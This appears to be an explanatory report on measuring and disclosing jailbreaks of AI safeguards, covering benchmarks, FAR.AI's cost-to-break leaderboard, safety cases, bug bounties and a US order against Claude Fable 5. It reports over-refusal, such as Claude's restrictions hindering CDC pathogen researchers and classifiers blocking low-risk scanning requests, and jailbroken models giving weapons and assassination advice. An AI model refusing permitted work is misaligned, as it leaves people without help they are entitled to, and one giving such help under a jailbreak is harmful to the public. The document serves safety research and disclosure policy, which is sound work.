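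Of these areas, only security has staffing figures. In its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles". Anthropic gave the figure as evidence that it protects its model weights, so it probably leaves out most of the people who build misuse safeguards.

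## Two ways to test a safeguard: refusal rates and the cost of breaking it

Anthropic tested its constitutional classifiers by measuring the share of automated jailbreak attempts that got through and the hours people spent looking for a universal jailbreak. A safeguard can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Safety work typically looks at the average case, meaning the share of harmful requests that gets through, while security work typically looks at the worst case, meaning how much effort a determined attacker needs to get through once.

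### Expected loss and worst case

Let ℓ(*s*, *x*) be the loss when a safeguard *s* meets a request *x*. It is 0 if the model refuses, 1 if it gives full harmful help, and somewhere in between for partial help. A developer who wants a good average takes a fixed set of *n* requests and looks for the safeguard with the lowest expected loss:

choose *s* to minimise (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*s*, *x*₁) + ℓ(*s*, *x*₂) + … + ℓ(*s*, *x*ₙ)]

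A developer who expects an attacker tries to limit the largest loss the attacker can cause:

choose *s* to minimise the maximum of ℓ(*s*, *x*) over all *x* in *A*

*A* contains every request the attacker could send, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so no test can try them all. Trying some of them gives only a lower bound on the maximum, which can prove that a safeguard is weak but not that it is strong. The maximum also doesn't distinguish a safeguard that takes a minute to fully break from one that takes a year, because it is 1 for both. Testers therefore tend to look for the successful attack that takes the least time or money, and report how much it took.

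A safeguard that rarely fails can still give good odds to an attacker who tries many times. If it fails on 1 request in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Someone who sends the same request 1,000 times will get many similar answers. Failures also cluster. One safeguard might fail at random on 1 request in 1,000, while another fails every time on a single subject that makes up a thousandth of the test set. Both score 99.9%, but an attacker interested in that subject will get past the second safeguard on the first try, while attackers interested in anything else never will. Attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their odds.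 A developer that bans an account after 20 suspicious requests cuts the attacker's chance from 63% to 2%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

### Benchmarks that count refusals

Scale AI's *Fortress* is a benchmark of 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart. For example, a request for a laboratory protocol for a nerve agent is paired with a request for one for aspirin. A panel of language models grades each answer with a prompt-specific checklist. The Average Risk Score measures how readily a model produces potentially harmful content, and the Over-Refusal Score measures how readily it refuses the harmless prompts.

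The harmless partners matter because a model that refused everything would have a perfect risk score. Over-refusal can also do serious harm. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

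Any average depends on which requests are included. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the same design to 1,235 tasks in English and Korean, and also varies whether a task is set in the United States or South Korea. This lets a tester separate the effects of language and setting. A safeguard trained mostly on English examples could have a good average on an English benchmark and still be weak in Korean.

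MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak benchmark that scores a model on harmful requests with and without known jailbreaks. The difference between the two scores is called the "resilience gap". If a model gives safe answers to 95% of plain requests and 75% of jailbroken ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. This shows how much of the model's good behaviour depends on users asking plainly. But a model that starts at 60% and falls to 55% has a much smaller gap and is worse in both conditions, so the gap means little without the two scores. The gap also averages over jailbreaks, whereas an attacker would use only the best one.

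### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes estimates of how often a single attack attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 54 models on its chemical and biological benchmarks, which use jailbreaks of one or several messages. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%.

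According to iAfrica, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, the tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The article gives no figures for this. A calculation from the published single-attempt rates shows roughly what persistence would do if attempts were independent:

| Biological misuse | One attempt (published) | 10 attempts (calculated) | 50 attempts (calculated) |
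|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | 3.3% | 29% | 81% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's for a single attempt, but after 50 attempts most attackers would have broken either model's safeguards. A difference that matters a lot for casual misuse may therefore matter much less against a patient attacker.

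Gray Swan's public attack contests suggest that the calculation overstates what most people can do. The tracker lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, 2.8% of which succeeded. That averages more than 1,200 attempts per person. If each attempt independently had a 2.8% chance of success, nearly everyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people (26%) did. This may be partly because many participants gave up after a few messages while a few sent thousands. Success also probably depends heavily on the attacker and the model. If so, the average participant's results are a poor guide for a developer worried about a rare, skilled attacker.

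### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to measure the attacker's cost directly in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the models available in July 2026 in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tested each model against 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together.

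Timm and colleagues count a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain. They tested in three stages to avoid running every combination on every request. A combination had to work on half of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others, before they ran it on the full set. An automatic grader counted an answer as a success if it was helpful and relevant and contained at least half the harmful information on a checklist.

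| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain harmful requests answered, of 360** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| **Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations** | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| **Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations** | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| **Average cost of finding one at random** | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 | $278 | $58 |

For the first row, Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without any jailbreak and counted it if the model complied at least once. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are equally safe, but the cost of breaking their safeguards differs by a factor of at least 50.

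Expertise made a large difference too. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly found more attacks on the same weak points, since he did best in the same domains as random search.

The dollar figures in the table are simple averages: the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and ten jailbreaks that are variations on one idea are harder to come across than ten separate ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for someone who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first success:

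cost ≈ (price per request) × (requests per combination) × (combinations tried) × (correction for near-duplicates)

This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the remaining combinations on 103 requests in total to be confident they are universal. The estimated cost, excluding biology, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Without the eight-request test, it rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. The models rank the same either way, so the comparison is more reliable than any particular price. All of these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

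Attackers can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach. If all four models could give the same help, the attacker's cost would be $58, however much the other three developers had spent on protection. Timm and colleagues didn't test whether the four give equally good help. They graded answers for detail and relevance, but not for accuracy or uplift.

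### What a result of zero means

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If a share *q* of all combinations worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 failures would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once *q* passes about 0.3%, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. Timm and colleagues use this kind of limit to calculate that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200.

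That figure is an average, so some attackers would spend less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost. The figure is also the same for every model and domain in which FAR.AI found nothing, including Grok 4.5 on biology, because it reflects how hard FAR.AI looked. It therefore can't show which of the unbroken safeguards is the strongest.

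The limit applies only to the kinds of attack that FAR.AI drew from. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's behaviour, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. This is a large omission for a worst-case test, since an adaptive opponent is the main reason to run one. Digital Trends, again summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The article doesn't give the model versions, so the Cisco result may not conflict with FAR.AI's zeros, but it is a reason not to read those zeros as proof of security.

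The grader's errors add some doubt about the biology results. People who checked 600 answers found that the grader had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The grader still registered ten universal jailbreaks for biology against an older model, Grok 4.3, so it doesn't miss them all. In 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, the checkers found no real jailbreaks. The zeros for those two developers therefore look more reliable than the zeros for Gemini and Grok on biology.

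FAR.AI's test also has no harmless requests. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 360 plain harmful requests before the model wrote anything, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether they would also block harmless questions, such as those about aspirin. The result would be much less impressive if they did, so the leaderboard needs to be paired with a test that includes harmless requests, such as FORTRESS.

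FAR.AI treats the test as a minimum. In its "Minimal Standard", it asks developers to withstand well-known attacks with defences that their competitors already use, and the announcement says that a model with no universal jailbreak "is not certified secure". Failing the test is much more informative than passing it, and the difference will grow as developers train their models against the listed attacks, because a worst-case test with a fixed list of attacks gradually becomes an average-case one. FAR.AI plans to keep adding attacks, which should slow this down.

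### How a safety case combines the two

Developers need more than a refusal rate or the price of a jailbreak to decide whether to release a model. A safeguard that costs $14,000 to break might stop a bored teenager but barely hinder a terrorist group. Developers also have to consider who might pay that much and what harm they would do.

One way to make that connection is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't help an attacker enough to matter. That argument fails once the model has dangerous abilities, so in the second kind the developer has to show that safeguards keep people from using them.

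Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. Three of the six authors work at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also times how long its own experts need to find jailbreaks. Although they call the result a *safety* case, they address it to "the AI security community". The developer in their example proceeds as follows:

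1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need.
2. A paid red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each member has fulfilled after each amount of time, and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model).
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Real bans would interrupt the red team too often, so members only learn when they would have lost an account, and a second team measures how long it takes to get a new one.
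4. The developer combines the results into an estimate *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.
5. An "uplift model" converts that time into expected harm.

Steps 2 to 4 come from security and assume a capable opponent with good incentives. The last step returns to the average case. Risk is the expected harm per year:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

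Here *a* is the expected number of people a year who seriously attempt the harm, and *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates this risk once with the guarded model and once without the model, and the difference is the uplift.

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. With safeguards they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, and only then does the attacker have the chance of success he would otherwise have had sooner:

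*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without safeguards

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack that takes 300 requests, each making five requests a day. Only those who finish can succeed, and each has a 10% chance. The safeguards add 40 days, and the attack would take 150 days without any model.

| | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
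|---|---|---|---|
| **Unguarded model** | 60 | 20% | 0.20 |
| **Guarded model** | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| **No model** | 150 | 1% | 0.01 |

The uplift is 0.19 successes a year for the unguarded model and 0.04 for the guarded one, and the developer would multiply each by *D*. The safeguards remove almost four fifths of the uplift because most people give up before breaking them, even though everyone in this example could break them given 40 days. The safeguards would therefore count as broken in a pure worst-case test.

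The result can be no more accurate than the estimate of how long attackers persist, which comes from expert surveys. If 15% of attackers, rather than 5%, were willing to spend 100 days, the guarded model's uplift would be 0.14, more than three times as high. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They are probably right if the developer publishes the range of results rather than only the favorable ones.

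### When one attacker does the work for the rest

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. For instance, they assume that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded model.

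The weakest assumption is probably that attempts are independent, so that each attacker has to find his own way past the safeguards. An expert may need weeks to break a safeguard for the first time, but once the jailbreak is published, a novice may be able to copy it in minutes. The safety case includes the argument that red-team members are more competent on average than individual novices, but that is the wrong comparison if novices can use the work of the best attacker in the world.

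In the example above, a freely available universal jailbreak would remove the 40-day delay for everyone and raise the uplift from 0.04 to 0.19. If there were a 20% chance that such a jailbreak circulated unnoticed all year, the expected uplift would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.19, or 0.07. That is 75% above the developer's estimate, even if the red team made no mistakes.

Clymer and colleagues anticipate this. The developer in their example keeps the red team working after release, has it search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. They also simulate a sudden failure of all the safeguards. With their example parameters, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level because attackers still need time to finish their projects. A correction within a month is therefore fast enough. If no repair works, the developer can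 restrict access to the model.

This response works if the developer finds out about the jailbreak in time. A jailbreak on a public forum is easy to notice, and one that only a few people know can't help many attackers, so the damage is limited in both cases. The dangerous case is a jailbreak that circulates privately among the small number of people who want to use it. If there are only ten serious attempts a year, one closed chat group could include most of the people making them. The developer may not find the jailbreak in its logs either, since classifiers often fail to recognise the jailbreaks that work.

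Such a group may be able to afford the search. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, so some novices could pay even FAR.AI's $14,200 lower bound for the two strongest models, if they can find someone with the skills and software to do the search.

Relying on the month of grace also means assuming that harm is slow. Building a biological weapon might take months, which gives the developer time to react. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave for future work the threats that unfold too quickly for the developer to make a repair. That may exclude much hacking, since an attacker who gets one working tool can use it the same day.

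## Bug bounties and whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues works only if the developer learns of new jailbreaks quickly, but the people who find them often work elsewhere. Software companies have had the same problem for decades and have a fairly settled routine for it, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. AI developers have copied parts of this routine, but most don't apply it to jailbreaks.

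### How software companies handle a reported flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that strangers can read customers' files on a company's server. The usual sequence is as follows:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, through an address the company publishes for this purpose.
2. The company's security staff triage the report. They reproduce the flaw, check that it falls within the scope of their programme and judge how serious it is.
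3. Engineers write a patch. The researcher stays silent in the meantime, usually for no more than a few months.
4. If the flaw is in software that other people run, it gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that everyone who uses the software can check whether they have the fix.
5. The company and the researcher publish the details. If the company runs a bug bounty, it also pays the researcher.

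The time limit keeps the company from burying the report. When a flaw affects several companies, or the company doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States. Since 1988 it has taken reports, contacted affected companies and published advisories.

Researchers also need legal protection, because testing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws or the owner's terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. This promise usually covers only testing within the programme's scope, so a company that puts jailbreaks out of scope may be withholding legal protection as well as the reward.

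Whether a jailbreak belongs in this system depends partly on the definition of a vulnerability. The CVE programme defines it as a weakness whose exploitation harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get a recipe for poison, nobody's data leaks and other customers' service is unaffected. Qi and colleagues would answer that the safeguard is part of the system and has lost its integrity, but a triager who reads the definition narrowly can close the report.

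In a statement published by CERT/CC, the Chinese developer DeepSeek classed one finding as "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", apparently because no real information had leaked.

### What the companies accept

Many AI companies have no rule on whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. At least 46% therefore had a channel but did not mention these risks, so researchers have to guess whether those companies welcome jailbreak reports.

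OpenAI divides reports among several programmes. Flaws that give people access to data or functions beyond their permissions go to its Security Bug Bounty, Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026. A newer Safety Bug Bounty covers other kinds of abuse, such as ways to evade an account ban. Jailbreaks are out of scope for that programme, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*.

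As an exception, OpenAI may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they open "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It won't pay for jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. The rule is less clear about a jailbreak that gives real help with a crime but has no discrete fix. The phrase "user harm" also fits misuse poorly, since the victim is usually someone other than the user.

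OpenAI runs separate bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Its *Agent bio bug bounty*, which opened on 17 July 2025, covered only ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. Entrants had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions. Under the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which took applications from 23 April 2026, the first person to get five answers with a single prompt, without triggering moderation, could earn $25,000. The programme was open only to vetted applicants, and its terms put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has since turned it into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

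For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic runs a private bounty that grew out of its 2025 classifier contests. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, participants need Anthropic's consent to discuss jailbreaks, even ones it has already fixed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a separate programme on HackerOne for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and send the same jailbreak to other developers.

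In October 2025, Google launched a separate bounty for AI, with rewards of up to $20,000, that excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, which a reward for a single report does little to support. It still encourages people to report them through its products. Google's earlier criteria for AI bugs (Google, 2023) had already ruled out harmful uses of its products that were possible with other tools, such as getting an answer available online.

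| | Route for a jailbreak | Reward | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, biology** | Private bounty | $50,000 if universal | Vetting and an NDA |
| **OpenAI, other subjects** | Generally out of scope | Case by case | Direct harm and a discrete fix |
| **Anthropic, weapons** | Private bounty | Paid | Acceptance and an NDA |
| **Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5** | Open programme | None | Agreed timing before publication |
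| **Google** | Feedback inside the product | None | No promise of action |

The closest match to ordinary vulnerability disclosure is therefore Anthropic's unpaid channel for one model and one kind of harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Google also has a form for legal complaints but doesn't guarantee that it will act on them. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer, so neither has a place to explain the method that produced it, which an engineer would need to know.

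Of the two critics, Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the training programme MATS who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers. They argue that outside pressure made Anthropic more open about hacking than about weapons, since the hacking channel followed the US government's action against Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. The timing is consistent with this, but there is also a more innocent explanation. Security researchers are used to publishing, and a software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model helped someone find. Nobody can protect people from a pathogen in the same way, so more secrecy about biological jailbreaks could be justified. It's harder to justify keeping those jailbreaks secret indefinitely after they have been fixed.

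### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The best argument for Google's position is that a jailbreak can be harder to trace and fix than an ordinary software bug. An engineer can often trace a bug to a faulty line of code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a machine-learning model learns from data instead of following logic written by a programmer, so the model's vulnerabilities are harder to pin down, though they can still be easy to exploit. Retraining a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave it open to a reworded version.

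Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes need to take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic built its classifiers for this kind of response and can retrain them on newly generated examples. Both sides may be right, since a developer can often close a particular route within days, while the underlying weakness, that a model can be persuaded to misbehave, remains for years. Bounties can help developers close particular routes even if they do nothing about the underlying weakness.

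It's also harder to confirm a jailbreak or tell whether a fix worked. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so a jailbreak may work only some of the time. Suppose one works in 30% of attempts. A triager who tries it once will wrongly reject the report 70% of the time, and one who tries it five times will do so about 17% of the time. If a patch then cuts the success rate to 3%, ten test attempts will all fail about 74% of the time. The developer may close the case even though an attacker who kept trying for an hour would probably still get through.

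The same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. In July 2026 Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, found that a prompt that had made ChatGPT produce sexual and violent images also worked on Grok (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that this makes universal jailbreaks a coordination problem rather than a bug at a single company.

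Software also has shared weaknesses, when many products use the same faulty component, and CERT/CC handles such cases. The comparison therefore holds to some extent, but AI has no equivalent institution. A shared software component also usually has one maintainer who can write one patch, whereas each AI developer has to adjust its own safeguards. The NDAs make this harder because they don't clearly allow someone who has reported a jailbreak to one developer to warn another. A person who signs OpenAI's NDA and then finds that the same prompt works on Gemini may have to choose between breaking the contract and keeping quiet.

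Publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed is more dangerous than publishing most software flaws. Attackers often need skill and time to turn a bug description into a working attack, but they can paste a jailbreak into a chat window immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. The evidence that a jailbreak works can also be hazardous. A convincing report of a jailbreak that elicits information about chemical weapons contains at least some of that information, so the company needs a safe place to receive it and staff fit to read it.

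A developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix a jailbreak for every user at once. With ordinary software, companies may take months to install a patch, and attackers study published patches to target those that haven't. Publishing a jailbreak after a hosted model is fixed should therefore be fairly safe, provided the fix also stops close variations. That makes a permanent ban on publication hard to defend for hosted models. The same reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, because a developer can't update copies people have already downloaded.

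Tightening a safeguard to stop a jailbreak can also block some legitimate requests, a drawback that most software patches don't have. Anthropic deliberately gives its hacking classifiers what it calls a safety margin, blocking some mostly harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifiers block a large fraction of requests that Anthropic itself considers low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. A triager therefore has to decide whether a jailbreak is serious enough to justify refusing more requests from defenders, a question that rarely arises with a flaw in a login page.

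### Mindgard's findings on Moonshot's models

In July 2026 Mindgard tested two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got past the safeguards of both. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Mindgard found the models also made recommendations and suggested further ideas.

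Moonshot told the BBC that it was looking into the findings internally and discussing them with Mindgard. It also said it welcomed third-party testing as an important part of improving AI safety.

Mindgard did not establish whether the advice on weapons or assassinations would have worked, and because it sells security testing, it benefits when its findings make the news. A software company wouldn't normally dismiss a report for either reason. Someone who shows that a security control can be bypassed doesn't have to prove that it protects anything valuable, and most people who report flaws hope for some credit.

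The findings covered both misuse of computing resources and advice on weapons. According to Mindgard, hackers could potentially use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 to run code on computing resources connected to the model, reach the internet from there, and attack others. A security team would see this as its responsibility, because a stranger is using machines in a way their owner didn't intend. Under most companies' rules, reports of weapons advice go elsewhere. Yet both problems came from the same jailbreak, so a company that sorts reports by type of harm might send one weakness to two teams, or to neither.

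Earlier, in October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, the developer of Grok, at the address the company gives for reporting problems with its models. He included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to this silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's record of known risks could later help an injured person prove negligence, so a company may be better off in court if it never acknowledged the email. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI, and later backed away from it. The testimony shows that one company cared about liability, but not that anyone ignored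 a report because of it, since an overworked team or a badly monitored inbox could also explain the silence.

### Proposals for reporting jailbreaks

In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out an early version of a jailbreak disclosure system in *From bugs to bypasses*, a post that builds on the NCSC's existing guidance on software vulnerabilities. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two bodies distinguish bounty programmes, which pay for jailbreaks, from disclosure programmes, which only accept reports. They want a developer to have mature security management before it opens either kind, because otherwise it may mishandle the reports it receives.

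They advise developers to define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success, to find and deal with the obvious weaknesses themselves before launch, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each conversation a unique ID. The ID would help with jailbreaks that work only some of the time, since the triager could look up the original exchange.

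The two bodies also warned about the burden of sorting through reports and said that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They left the hardest questions open, including how to judge severity, how to handle attacks that also work on other models, and how public such programmes should be.

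Shayne Longpre and colleagues had made a broader proposal earlier that year, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They use the word "flaw" for both safety and security problems, so that someone who finds a jailbreak wouldn't first have to establish that it is a vulnerability. They propose standard report forms with rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with a legal safe harbour, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone affected.

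The safe harbour is probably the easiest of these measures to introduce and may be the most urgent. Anyone who tests whether a model will help with a weapon has to ask it for that help, which violates the developer's usage policy. A researcher who does this outside an approved programme looks much like an attacker in the logs and may lose their account. But a real attacker could claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbour would need conditions that an honest tester can meet and an attacker would want to avoid, such as prompt reporting and a ban on keeping or sharing the harmful answers.

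Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes they could make immediately: limited NDAs, public criteria for what counts as a serious jailbreak, year-round reporting channels that cover many kinds of harm, and regular sharing of jailbreaks among companies. Their NDA would still require the finder to keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret. But after a fix or a set period, the finder could describe the work in general terms, and could inform governments and other affected developers without asking first.

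This is a sensible compromise, though it gives the public less information than a software advisory does. A network administrator can use a CVE entry to check whether her own systems are exposed. Outsiders who read only that someone broke a model's biological safeguards in March and the developer repaired them in April mostly learn how well the developer is doing. That information is still useful to regulators, who would otherwise have to rely on the company's account.

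In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would verify submitters' identities, grade their reports by a common standard, notify every affected developer at the same time and set a deadline for fixes. Participating companies would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people break each model's safeguards and how long the fixes take. Its files would contain working jailbreaks for most major models, so it would need better security than many of the companies it served.

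In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities took a first step toward a clearinghouse by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's coordination process. It depends on developers choosing to take part, and a company that ignores a researcher's email might ignore CERT/CC too. If a software vendor doesn't respond, a coordinator can publish the flaw after a deadline, which warns customers and embarrasses the vendor into fixing it. Publishing an unfixed jailbreak for biological weapons would endanger the public to punish the developer, so a clearinghouse would need another way to apply pressure, such as disclosing that a report has gone unanswered but not the jailbreak itself.

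## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to its developer, Anthropic, much as a disclosure programme would have asked them to. The US government also learned of the jailbreak and put the model under export controls about a day later. Anthropic then switched the model off worldwide.

### From release to return

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.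 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn, cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen people for *The week that changed AI*, their account of what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

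On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI "czar", wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either. A source on Anthropic's side told Herrera and Nolan that the warning was unexpected, and that the company had argued the jailbreak was simple and other models could do the same things. Both accounts could be true, since a company that considers a finding minor may well refuse to withdraw a product over it.

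A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

Anthropic's engineers and government officials then negotiated for over two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed offline until 1 July, after Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

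### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to foreign users wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

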